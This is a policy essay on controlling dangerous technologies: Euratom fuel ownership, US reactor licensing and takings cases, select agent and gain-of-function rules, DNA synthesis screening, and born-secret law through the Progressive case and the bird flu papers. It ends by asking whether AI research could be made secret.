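Six European countries chose formal common ownership of fissile materials in 1957, when they founded the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom). CVCE's *Euratom's monopoly over the supply of fissile materials* describes a fierce dispute over the idea. France argued that a monopoly would guarantee all users fair access to fuel and ensure effective controls on its use. France also hoped to give Euratom influence in nuclear affairs comparable to that of the United States and the Soviet Union.

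Article 86 of the European Union's *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) makes special fissile materials, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, the property of the Community. Article 87 gives whoever lawfully holds them an "unlimited right of use and consumption", subject to duties such as safeguards and health rules. The Community keeps an account of the material's value, but the holder bears any loss or keeps any gain when the price changes.

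An economist would probably call the power company the owner, because it uses up the fuel and profits or loses from changes in its price, although it cannot dispose of the material as it likes. The Community's title gives it far less control than the US government's title did in 1946, when private users could hold material only with the Atomic Energy Commission's permission and in the amounts it allowed.

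The Community's control over contracts seems to displace contract law more than Article 86 displaces property law. Article 52 of the European Union text gives the Euratom Supply Agency the exclusive right to conclude supply contracts for ores, source materials (such as natural uranium) and special fissile materials, whether they come from inside or outside the Community. A power company and a uranium mine therefore cannot make a binding supply contract by themselves. The Agency also has an option to buy European producers' output, which they must normally offer to it before using, selling or storing it.

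Other articles limit the Agency's power. It must meet every order unless a legal or practical obstacle prevents this, and it may not discriminate between users based on how they plan to use the fuel, unless that use is unlawful or breaks a foreign supplier's conditions. If it cannot deliver within a reasonable time, or only at an excessive price, the European Commission can let users buy directly from abroad for a year at a time. In practice, power companies usually negotiate terms with suppliers themselves and then send the contract to the Agency to conclude.

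The Euratom Supply Agency describes its mission as regular and equitable supply for all users. Despite the Agency's exclusive right, Europe still depends on a few countries for uranium. The Agency can refuse a contract, but it cannot increase the amount of uranium available in friendlier countries. According to World Nuclear News' *US, EU bodies report on nuclear fuel market situation*, four countries delivered over 83% of the European Union's natural uranium in 2025, and Russia still supplied a significant share, at 2,346 tonnes.

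| Arrangement | Who owns the material | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|
| US law from 1946 | Atomic Energy Commission | Anyone the Commission chooses to supply |
| International authority proposed in 1946 | The authority | Nations that lease fuel from it |
| US law from 1954 | US government | Licensed companies, which pay for what they consume |
| US law from 1964 | Licensed companies | Licensed companies |
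| Euratom | The Community | Any lawful holder, subject to treaty duties |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Whoever national law says | Members, under international inspection |

### How a reactor gets its licence

The United States has controlled civilian nuclear power mostly through licences since private ownership began. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing in 1975. The US Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (1988) explains that a company traditionally needs one permission to build a plant and another to operate it.

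1. The company applies for a construction permit. It submits a preliminary design, an analysis of possible accidents and a report on the environmental effects.
2. The regulator's staff review the design and the site, and an independent panel, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, gives its opinion. The staff assess the environmental effects, and people whom the plant would affect can contest the application at a hearing.
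3. If the regulator grants the permit, the company builds the plant at its own risk while inspectors check the work.
4. The company applies for an operating licence with its final design. The regulator must refuse if it believes the licence would endanger national security or public health and safety.
5. Once the plant is running, resident inspectors monitor it from the site. A first licence lasts up to 40 years, and the company can apply to renew it for up to 20 years at a time.
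6. The regulator can order changes at any point, or suspend or revoke the licence. In 1987 it shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room.

A company can spend billions of dollars building a plant under a construction permit and then fail to get an operating licence. Since 1989 it has been able to apply for a combined licence instead, which settles most safety questions before construction. The regulator then checks that the finished plant matches the approved design. The regulator can also certify a standard design in advance, so that each buyer does not have to settle the same design questions again.

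In May 2025 President Trump ordered the regulator to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months and applications to keep existing reactors running within a year. He also told it to confine the advisory committee's reviews to novel or noteworthy issues, and to reconsider the assumption that any dose of radiation carries some risk of cancer. The order required the regulator to revise all its rules and issue the final versions by November 2026. In 2025 the regulator made one useful change, extending how long a design certification lasts from 15 years to 40.

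A deadline moves some of the risk back to the public if the staff have too little time to understand a new design. Letting them refuse an incomplete application can avoid this, but the company may then have to apply again.

### Whether regulation made reactors expensive

The cost of building an American reactor rose several times over between the late 1960s and the late 1980s, even after adjusting for inflation. Many in the industry blame the regulator, which repeatedly tightened its rules, especially after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Companies with half-built plants had to tear out and replace finished work. But they were also paying very high interest rates, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected, so some chose to delay construction. Comparing plants finished before and after 1979 therefore doesn't separate the effect of regulation from these other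 causes.

Comparisons between countries help a little in judging how regulation affects reactor costs. *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) covers 349 reactors in seven countries. Costs rose steeply in the United States, rose more slowly in several other countries and fell in South Korea, so reactors do not have to become more expensive as a country builds more of them. These differences can't be attributed to regulation alone, however, because South Korea also built similar reactors repeatedly with an experienced workforce. The figures also leave out interest during construction, so they understate the cost of delay.

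*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) found that "soft" costs outside the reactor hardware, such as supervising workers, caused more than half of the increase in American construction costs between 1976 and 1987. The cost of the containment building (the thick shell around the reactor) more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of this increase. In recent projects, workers were up to 13 times less productive than the industry had expected.

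These results are evidence against the view that safety equipment alone made reactors expensive. They are weaker evidence that the regulator was not responsible, because a cost breakdown shows where the money went but not why. A company may hire more supervisors because its managers planned badly or because inspectors demand paperwork for every weld. Both probably happened, and their effects are hard to separate with these data.

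The two Vogtle reactors in Georgia, which entered service in 2023 and 2024, suggest that a quicker review would not be enough. Their owners applied for a combined licence in 2008 and received it in 2012. The budget grew from about $14 billion to more than $30 billion during construction, as the main contractor went bankrupt and workers redid faulty work. An 18-month review would have saved more than two years at the start but would not have prevented most of the later overruns. Changing the safety rules themselves might save more, but would sacrifice whatever protection those rules provide. None of these studies measures that protection, so we cannot tell from them whether the rules were worth their cost.

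### When a lost investment earns no compensation

Licensing also exposes a company to changes in government policy. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use. In 1946 Congress took title to fissionable material and offered to pay for it. It is less clear whether the government owes compensation when it leaves a company with its plant but forbids the only use for which the company built it.

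Allied-General Nuclear Services received a permit in December 1970 to build a reprocessing plant at Barnwell, South Carolina. Reprocessing separates plutonium and leftover uranium from spent reactor fuel so that a reactor can use them again, but a foreign government or terrorist could use the plutonium in a bomb. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reprocessing plant. In April 1977 President Carter deferred commercial reprocessing in the United States indefinitely to help limit the spread of nuclear weapons, and that December the regulator ended most of the licence proceedings.

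The company sued for $500 million. By then President Reagan had lifted the reprocessing ban, but the company had not tried to revive its application. In *Allied-General Nuclear Services v. United States*, Judge Yannello of the Claims Court ruled against the company, although he accepted for the purpose of his ruling that officials had urged private firms to enter the business and that the government had then given up reprocessing as a "bargaining chip" in talks with other countries.

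Yannello still found no taking, because when Allied-General began to build, the law already required a licence and allowed refusal on security grounds. He compared the case with *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), in which a pesticide maker had given the government confidential test data. The Supreme Court held that disclosure might require compensation if the company had submitted the data while the law promised secrecy, but not if it had submitted them after the law changed to permit disclosure. Allied-General had no comparable promise that it would be allowed to operate.

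The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit agreed in 1988 for two independent reasons. According to the US Department of Justice brief, it held that nobody has a right to use property in a way that endangers the public, and that the spread of nuclear weapons was such a danger. It also held that the company had built the plant knowing that the government could refuse a licence for unforeseen reasons. Encouragement from officials did not amount to a contract. The brief is one side's argument, but the Supreme Court left the decision in place.

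Other companies also lost money. NL Industries had built a costly fleet to carry spent fuel to Barnwell, and the fleet became useless. Nichols (1988), in *NL Industries, Inc. v. the United States*, held that losing a customer is not a taking, but left the company's separate contract claims to the lower court. A later case extended the principle to new costs. According to ELR's summary, *Atlas Corp. v. United States* (1990), uranium producers had to pay to stabilise their radioactive waste even though Congress imposed the duty decades after their first government contracts.

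The Atomic Energy Act would have expressly required the government to pay compensation if it had occupied the Barnwell plant or run it itself. Refusing to license a plant can destroy nearly as much value for the owner without costing the government anything. A ban is therefore cheaper for taxpayers than state ownership, but it also gives officials less reason to weigh the ban's benefits against the owner's losses. Companies that understand this risk will demand higher returns before they build, or ask for a contract that promises compensation.

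Later decisions have weakened both of the appeal court's reasons. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a government that removes all economic value from land must usually pay the owner, even if it says it is preventing harm, unless older principles of property or nuisance law already prohibited the use. In *Palazzolo v. Rhode Island* (2001), it held that buying land after a restriction took effect does not automatically defeat a claim. The government would probably still have a strong position in a case like Barnwell, because the company never had permission to operate and could put the site to other uses. Its position would be weaker against an owner whose business was lawful without a licence when he invested, and whose property the ban made worthless.

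## Permits, funding conditions and order screening for dangerous pathogens

Congress never took ownership of dangerous pathogens as it did of plutonium. Making plutonium takes a reactor, but anthrax bacteria live in soil, and a skilled microbiologist can grow a large stock from one vial. Until the 1990s, the law treated a culture already inside the United States much like any other laboratory supply. Laboratories could keep it, suppliers could sell it, and anyone it harmed could sue.

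### What tort law and fraud law missed

In late 1959 or early 1960, a foot-and-mouth virus imported from Africa allegedly escaped from a laboratory at Pirbright in southern England and infected cattle. According to Insurance Times' *Many businesses directly affected cannot claim compensation*, markets in nearby Farnham and Guildford were cancelled because of the outbreak. Two auctioneering firms lost income and sued in *Weller v Foot and Mouth Disease Research Institute* (1966).

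The auctioneers lost, even assuming the laboratory had been careless. According to the Lloyd's Law Reports headnote to *Weller & Co. v. Foot and Mouth Disease Research Institute* (1965), a negligence claim required a risk of direct injury to a person or property, and the auctioneers owned no cattle. Their claim under *Rylands v Fletcher* also failed. Mr Justice Widgery pointed out that an escape of the virus in a farming district could foreseeably affect almost every business there, so a laboratory that owed a duty to the auctioneers would owe one to nearly everybody.

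The ruling weakens a laboratory's incentive to prevent escapes, even if it has plenty of money. Suppose an escape costs cattle owners £1 million and other local businesses £9 million. The laboratory can expect to pay only £1 million of the £10 million. The gap between what it pays and the overall loss is smaller than £9 million, because farmers may sell their animals through auctioneers elsewhere, who gain some of what the local firms lose. But a closed market also causes losses that no other business gains.

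Pirbright was the source of another outbreak in 2007. Old Square Chambers' *D Pride Partners a firm ors v Institute for Animal Health ors* describes claims over animals that suffered because their owners could not move them. The court assumed, for the hearing, that negligence had let the virus escape through faulty drains. It still struck out the claims in 2009, partly because the proposed duty would have covered too many people.

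American law had a different gap. In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a former member of the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, ordered freeze-dried plague bacteria by mail from the American Type Culture Collection, a Maryland repository. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Citizen Scientists Attract Attention of Authorities*, he used someone else's credentials and might have succeeded if he hadn't called a few days later to ask about the shipment. The employee who answered became suspicious and alerted the authorities.

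Prosecutors then had trouble finding a crime to charge him with. Since 1990 it had been an offence to hold a pathogen for use as a weapon, but Harris said he was researching a book. Prosecutors were amazed that possession itself was legal, according to *PLA_gue Germ Terrorism* (1995), a mailing-list summary of a *Washington Post* report. The state first charged him with receiving stolen property. He later pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud, and The Spokesman-Review's *Supremacist Pleads Guilty In Plague Case* reports a sentence of 18 months' probation.

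The fraud charge depended on Harris's lie to the supplier. If the supplier had not chosen to check its customers, he could have bought the same bacteria without committing a crime.

### From shipments to possession

*Bioterrorism*, an official history from the Federal Select Agent Program, explains that Congress responded to the Harris case in 1996 with section 511 of the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act. The health department drew up a list of dangerous agents, and laboratories had to register before shipping or receiving them. A laboratory that already had plague bacteria could keep them without registering, so the government still had no full record of who held which agents.

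In autumn 2001, letters containing anthrax spores made 22 people ill and killed five of them. That October Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which banned certain "restricted persons" from possessing listed agents. Restricted persons include people with serious criminal convictions, fugitives, people unlawfully in the country and citizens of states that the US government accuses of sponsoring terrorism. The Act also made it a crime for anyone to possess a biological agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies.

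The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002 extended the registration requirement, which had covered transfer, to possession and use. Since then, a person who buys plague bacteria without registering has committed an offence, even if they bought it honestly.

A drafting error briefly reopened the gap for some agents. In 2018 a federal judge in Georgia dismissed a charge of unregistered possession of ricin, a poison made from castor beans, because the criminal statute's cross-references were outdated. Congress corrected them in 2019.

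### How the select agent system works

A select agent is a pathogen or toxin on the federal list. The health and agriculture departments jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program. The 2024 figures below come from its tenth annual report.

1. **Listing.** The two departments list agents that could pose a severe threat to people, animals or plants, and must review the list every two years. The agriculture department republished its part in December 2024, as Justia's *Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service December 17, 2024* (2024) records. A 2010 executive order, reproduced in the notes to the US Code, created a stricter category called Tier 1 for agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse.
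2. **Registration.** A laboratory must say which agents it will hold, where it will keep them and what work it will do. It also names an official who is responsible for compliance. At the end of 2024, 230 organisations had registrations.
3. **Personnel checks.** The FBI searches its records for each person who wants access. At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had approval. The checks identified 18 restricted persons that year, seven of them because they were in the country unlawfully.
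4. **Security.** The laboratory writes plans for security, safety and emergencies and tests them every year. For Tier 1 agents it must add physical barriers and keep assessing whether staff remain suitable.
5. **Transfers.** Both laboratories need official approval before an agent moves between them. The programme approved 231 transfers in 2024, and laboratories completed 188.
6. **Inspection.** Officials carried out 196 inspections in 2024.
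7. **Reports and penalties.** A laboratory must immediately report any theft, loss or release, and the departments send Congress a yearly account, such as the Federal Select Agent Program's *Report to Congress* (2021). Officials can suspend or revoke a registration or seek civil fines. Unregistered possession can bring up to five years in prison, and a restricted person can get ten.

A registered laboratory still owns its cultures, but it cannot sell them to whomever it likes, and officials can refuse its staff access to them. These controls do not change tort law, so a person injured by an escaped pathogen must still sue in the ordinary way and prove where the pathogen came from, except where special rules for vaccines and emergency medicines apply.

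Suspensions and revocations are rare. In 2024 officials suspended or revoked no registrations, referred one organisation for investigation and possible fines, and notified the FBI of 14 matters. This could mean that laboratories comply well or that officials prefer persuasion, but the figures don't show which.

### Accidents, insiders and unregistered laboratories

The Federal Select Agent Program reports that since 2003, work with select agents in regulated laboratories has killed no laboratory workers and caused no reported illness among the public. This is a good record, but it depends partly on laboratories reporting their own accidents. Texas A&M University failed to report a worker's infection with the bacterium *Brucella* in 2006. Officials learned of it only after an outside group requested the university's records, and they suspended the university's select agent work. The university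 later paid $1 million.

The best-known failure involved samples that the rules did not cover. For years the Defense Department shipped live anthrax bacteria to laboratories in several states and other countries, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*. The spores came from Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah that irradiated them and tested them to confirm they were dead. In May 2015 a private laboratory in Maryland grew live bacteria from one of the samples. No one is known to have fallen ill.

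Dead anthrax is not a select agent, so nobody had to approve these shipments or check who received them. The system therefore depended on the Army's test, which could miss a few surviving spores. In 2017 the government began requiring laboratories to prove that their method of killing an agent works, and to keep records of each use.

Personnel checks have a similar weakness, because a records search finds only people who already have a record. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at an Army laboratory, sent the 2001 anthrax letters. He died in 2008 before facing charges, and a National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone did not prove where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the man whose attack led to the registration law would probably have passed the law's background check. The continuing assessments for Tier 1 staff are meant to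 catch such people, but they depend on colleagues noticing a change and reporting it.

The select agent list also leaves out the virus that causes Covid-19, although it includes certain hybrids of that virus with the 2003 SARS virus. A hospital laboratory that finds a listed agent in a patient's sample need not register if it reports the finding and destroys or transfers the sample within a set time. Inspectors do not visit laboratories that never register. In 2022 a city official in Reedley, California, discovered an unlicensed laboratory after noticing a garden hose running into a building that was supposed to be empty.

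Stricter rules can also drive away careful scientists. The 2010 executive order warned that the cost and complexity of compliance could discourage legitimate research. Some scientists drew the same lesson from the case of Thomas Butler, a plague specialist at Texas Tech University. Prosecutors charged him in 2003 with smuggling samples and lying about them. According to FAS, a jury acquitted him of those charges but convicted him on 47 of 69 counts, and he received two years in prison. Most of the convictions concerned fraud and payments for research, so prosecutors again relied largely on property and contract law.

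### Smallpox and the weapons treaty

Smallpox has much stricter controls, which are possible because the virus no longer circulates. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. By international agreement, only the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and the Vector institute in Siberia may keep the virus. WHO inspects both sites, and its advisers review proposed research.

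In 2004 Congress made it a crime to knowingly make, acquire, transfer or possess smallpox virus without the health secretary's authority. The minimum sentence is 25 years, and prosecutors need not prove intent to harm. The ban also covers modified viruses that contain more than 85% of the smallpox gene sequence, so small changes do not avoid it. For private laboratories this amounts to an inalienability rule, because neither payment nor a good safety record entitles them to hold the virus.

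Even this ban cannot be enforced against a sample that everybody has forgotten. In July 2014 a worker clearing a storage room at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), near Washington, found vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s. Two still contained live virus. Officials had said for decades that the only American stock was in Atlanta.

No international permit system covers other pathogens. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but it has no verification system comparable to nuclear safeguards. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant at Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

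Negotiators spent several years on an inspection agreement, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets. The objection about cheating has some merit. Nuclear inspectors can look for a missing 8 kilograms of plutonium, but a laboratory can regrow a stolen culture and leave its inventory unchanged. Much of the equipment that makes vaccines can also make weapons. Biological inspectors would therefore have to judge what the owner intends to do, which the Acheson–Lilienthal board hoped to avoid for atomic plants.

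### Safety rules attached to research grants

The US government can also control research by paying for it. A scientist who accepts a grant agrees to its conditions, and the government can stop paying if she breaks them. This is close to ordinary contract law, although the government writes nearly all the terms.

NIH has used grants in this way since 1976, when it issued guidelines on genetic engineering. If an institution receives any NIH money for such research, the guidelines apply to all its genetic engineering, even projects a private donor pays for. The institution must set up a biosafety committee, with at least two outside members, to review experiments. A company that takes no NIH money need not follow the guidelines unless a law requires it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed such a law in 1977 that applied to private laboratories in the city as well as Harvard and MIT.

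Later conditions dealt with experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous. Such experiments became controversial in 2011, when two teams tried to publish their work on bird flu. President Trump's executive order of 5 May 2025, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, stopped federal funding for dangerous "gain-of-function" work until officials wrote a new policy, which they released in July 2026.

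*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, including making an agent spread more easily, helping it resist treatment and recreating an extinct one. If a project might produce one of these outcomes, an independent federal panel must review it before an agency decides whether to fund it. The policy also bans funding for research in countries that officials designate as being of concern.

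Earlier policies relied partly on lists of pathogens, which a scientist could check in minutes. Now she must predict in writing whether her experiment could cause "significant negative societal consequences." The panel may audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project carries no such risk. If her answer is wrong, she and her institution can lose their current federal funding and become ineligible for more for up to five years. Some scientists will probably avoid useful but borderline experiments. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports a fear among infectious disease experts that the restrictions will weaken preparation for future outbreaks.

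Work that NIH paused in June 2025 stays suspended until agencies finish their guidance and set up the reviews, according to Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026).

The penalties go beyond those for ordinary breach of contract. New grants must state that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay, which is meant to bring false statements under the False Claims Act. That law allows triple damages and lets a private whistleblower, such as a laboratory technician, help enforce the policy by suing on the government's behalf and keeping a share of the money. However, the Supreme Court held in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) that calling a condition material does not automatically make it so.

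These rules largely do not apply to privately funded laboratories. An institution that receives federal life sciences money must report its privately funded gain-of-function work every year. The U.S. Government strongly encourages, but does not require, institutions that receive no such money to adopt similar reviews, and warns that failing to do so may count against them if they apply for it later. It acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all such research by American organisations would require a new statute. The policy also does not prohibit designing a pathogen purely on a computer, unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person on the list of concerns.

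### Screening DNA orders

Harris needed a supplier that kept plague bacteria in stock. In 2002 scientists built poliovirus from chemically synthesised DNA, showing that some pathogens can be made without an existing stock. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, date the start of private efforts to prevent misuse of the technique to that experiment. Customers can now send a company a DNA sequence as text and receive the molecules by post. The select agent rules cover some genetic material that can directly produce a listed virus or toxin, but they do not cover most ordinary pieces of DNA.

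Many suppliers voluntarily screen orders by comparing each requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. If a sequence matches, the supplier investigates the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to make it. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, have committed to a common screening protocol. The protocol closely resembles the health department's voluntary guidance, according to AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026).

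Contract law already lets a DNA supplier choose its customers, and the supplier relies on that freedom when it rejects an order. But the rejected customer can go to a company that doesn't screen. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, an executive at a DNA supplier, writes that screening costs money and delays orders, so a provider that skips it may win the business. He also warns that comparing orders with known sequences becomes less reliable when AI can redesign a sequence but keep its dangerous function.

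The government first tried to strengthen screening through grant conditions. A 2024 framework required federally funded life scientists to buy only from suppliers that followed screening rules (summarised in ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). The May 2025 executive order required officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. They published the replacement on 5 November 2026, about 15 months late, and it takes full effect in October 2027.

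The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) is a non-profit group that also works on biological risks. Its *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a policy under which grantees may buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. The suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the units that make up DNA), report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, will test the screening systems instead of relying on suppliers' own claims.

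The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that let a laboratory make DNA without ordering it. A newly sold machine must not run any job that a verified screening system hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

The conditions formally bind grantees, but suppliers that want their business must also comply. A supplier with many university customers may find it simpler to screen every order, while one that sells only to private companies has little reason to pay for screening. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that the size of the American market could spread screening abroad without a treaty. That is plausible for large exporters, but much less so for a small foreign supplier with no American customers.

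*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays several other criticisms from an article in *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but warned that someone could evade the length threshold by splitting an order among suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the policy does not cover benchtop machines already in use, and that scientists can alter a pathogen without synthesising it from scratch. Drew Endy of Stanford University considered verified screening real progress but doubted whether NIST would receive enough money for the work.

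### Bills to cover every supplier

Closing the funding gap would take a statute, and Congress has two bills before it. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741) in January 2026. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require gene synthesis providers to screen both orders and customers, according to The National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). A bipartisan House bill, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August and went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). California's Assembly Bill 1864 would impose similar duties within the state, though Gammack fears that a patchwork of state rules would be easy to avoid.

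The DNA synthesis industry largely supports mandatory screening. In June 2026 leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter calling for it, alongside the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Responsible suppliers gain if the law makes their rivals bear the same costs. Established companies might also welcome rules that new competitors cannot afford, and Hopkins lists regulatory capture among the risks. This risk seems modest while screening software is cheap, and AEI notes that several tools are free. It would grow if the rules required expensive certification or many specialist staff.

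NTI wants Congress to merge the two bills and cover every supplier, reseller and maker of benchtop machines, whoever the customer is. Neither bill had become law by mid-November 2026, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Until Congress acts, a future president can revise or withdraw the November policy without a vote.

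## Secrecy of dangerous research and its limits in free speech law

Licences and order checks control who can obtain plutonium or plague bacteria, but they do not stop anyone from publishing how to make a weapon. A government also cannot recall a published method as it can leased nuclear fuel. The United States has therefore tried to keep some research secret. But the US First Amendment protects free speech, and courts are especially hostile to orders that stop publication in advance.

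### Information that is secret from its creation

Under the executive order that governs most government secrets in the United States, information becomes classified only when an authorised official judges that its disclosure would damage national security. The information must also belong to the government, come from work done by or for it, or be under its control. The order therefore does not cover dangerous findings that a private physicist works out from library books.

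Congress created the category of Restricted Data in 1946. It covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material, and the use of that material to produce energy, unless officials have released the data. Lawyers call such information "born secret". Under the government's reading, a physicist's notes become Restricted Data as she writes them, even if she has no security clearance and never promised to keep anything secret.

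Anyone who discloses Restricted Data with reason to believe the disclosure will harm the United States or help another country faces up to ten years in prison, or up to life if they intend that result. The attorney general can also ask a court to stop a disclosure before it happens.

The government has seldom used these powers against private researchers. In 2001 the Department of Energy classified privately developed information about a new way to enrich uranium, the only publicly known case of its kind. Mark (2025) writes in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* that even when spies or leakers pass on Restricted Data, prosecutors often charge them under the Espionage Act instead. Mark adds that officials sometimes avoid prosecution because a public trial could reveal more secrets.

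### Secrecy orders on patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers every field of technology but applies only to people who seek a patent. Normally an inventor publishes an invention in return for exclusive rights for a limited time. Under the Act, the patent office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. An order lasts a year, but agencies can renew it repeatedly. More than 5,000 orders are in force, and some bind inventors who received no government funding.

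An inventor can claim compensation for the damage a secrecy order causes and for any use the government makes of the invention. This is a liability rule, like the one Congress applied to patents on peaceful atomic inventions in 1946. Compensation may be hard to get, because the inventor must prove what buyers would have paid for something they were not allowed to see. A person whose own work becomes Restricted Data, however, has no general right to compensation under the Atomic Energy Act.

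The Act is also easy to avoid. A scientist who cares more about publishing than about a patent can send her results straight to a journal. Agencies also sometimes drop secrecy orders when people protest. In 1978 the National Security Agency had a secrecy order placed on an encryption device designed by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, but dropped the order within months after he and his university protested.

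### The hydrogen bomb article

The main test of the born-secret rule came in 1979. *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article on the hydrogen bomb by Howard Morland, a freelance journalist without a security clearance. Morland said he had relied on public documents, interviews and authorised tours of nuclear plants. He wanted to show that secrecy kept the public out of decisions about weapons. When the editors sent the manuscript to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy, officials replied that it contained Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it. The editors refused, and the government sued.

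The government was asking for a prior restraint, an order that forbids speech before it is published. American courts presume such orders unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people".

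Judge Robert Warren nevertheless stopped *The Progressive* from publishing the disputed material. He distinguished the Pentagon Papers because they were historical and no statute had authorised an injunction against them, whereas the Atomic Energy Act authorised one here. He doubted that the article would let a reader build a bomb at home, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country build one sooner. He reasoned that wrongly blocking publication would damage free speech, but wrongly allowing it might contribute to nuclear war.

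This reasoning resembles an expected-loss calculation, and it has the same weakness when nobody knows the probability. Almost any restraint looks justified if the possible loss is large enough and the judge does not ask how much publishing the article would change the chance of that loss. The defense argued that the information was already public, and one researcher found a relevant report on open library shelves at Los Alamos. The government said it had declassified that report by mistake, and Warren kept the injunction in place.

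The order bound the magazine but could not stop others from working out the same ideas. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons in his spare time, wrote his own account in a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. The *Madison Press Connection* printed it on 16 September 1979, while the appeal was pending. The government abandoned its case the next day, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article that November.

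No appeal court ruled on the injunction, and a district judge's decision does not bind other courts. Courts have therefore not settled whether Congress can make privately created information secret from the moment it is created, whether a statute makes a prior restraint easier to justify, or whether a judge may restrain someone who only assembled public facts. The lawsuit also created a practical problem, because it signalled to foreign weapons programmes that Morland's article was worth reading.

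### The bird flu papers

American law has no equivalent of Restricted Data for biology. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin, both funded by the NIH, submitted papers on how H5N1 bird flu might spread between mammals. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions but omit details that would let someone repeat the work. The board could not compel the journals to comply, though a scientist who relies on federal grants may hesitate to ignore federal advice.

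The journals delayed publication, and flu researchers agreed to pause similar experiments. Officials then had to decide who should receive the missing details. A laboratory monitoring dangerous strains in Asia might need them as much as one in Atlanta, and no system existed for sharing them only with suitable people. In February 2012, experts at a WHO meeting favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. In March, the advisory board read revised versions and reversed its position, voting for publication unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. The journals had published both by the end of June.

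The Dutch government imposed the firmest legal restraint by requiring Fouchier to obtain an export licence before sending his revised manuscript to *Science*. He applied under protest and received the licence. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeal court set that judgment aside on procedural grounds two years later, so this dispute also ended without a clear ruling on free speech.

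The recommendations allowed several months for discussion and avoided a constitutional fight because two journals and a few scientists were willing to wait. They would probably have failed with an author who, like Morland, saw publication itself as the goal.

### Could AI research be secret too?

Mark asks whether the US government could classify AI research as it does nuclear research, and whether it could require approval before a company releases a model. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with AI risks, supervised the project. MIRI describes the project as a starting point on a subject outside its team's expertise.

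Mark thinks the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that developers use to train and run models, because people write them in programming languages, teach them and argue about them. He thinks it probably does not protect a model's weights, because nobody writes or discusses billions of numbers one by one, and they function as instructions to a machine. He expects courts to protect a model's outputs as speech by the person using it, and perhaps also because readers have a right to receive them. Bartholdi (2026), in *AI + 1A*, goes further and argues that a company's choices of training data and guardrails are protected editorial decisions.

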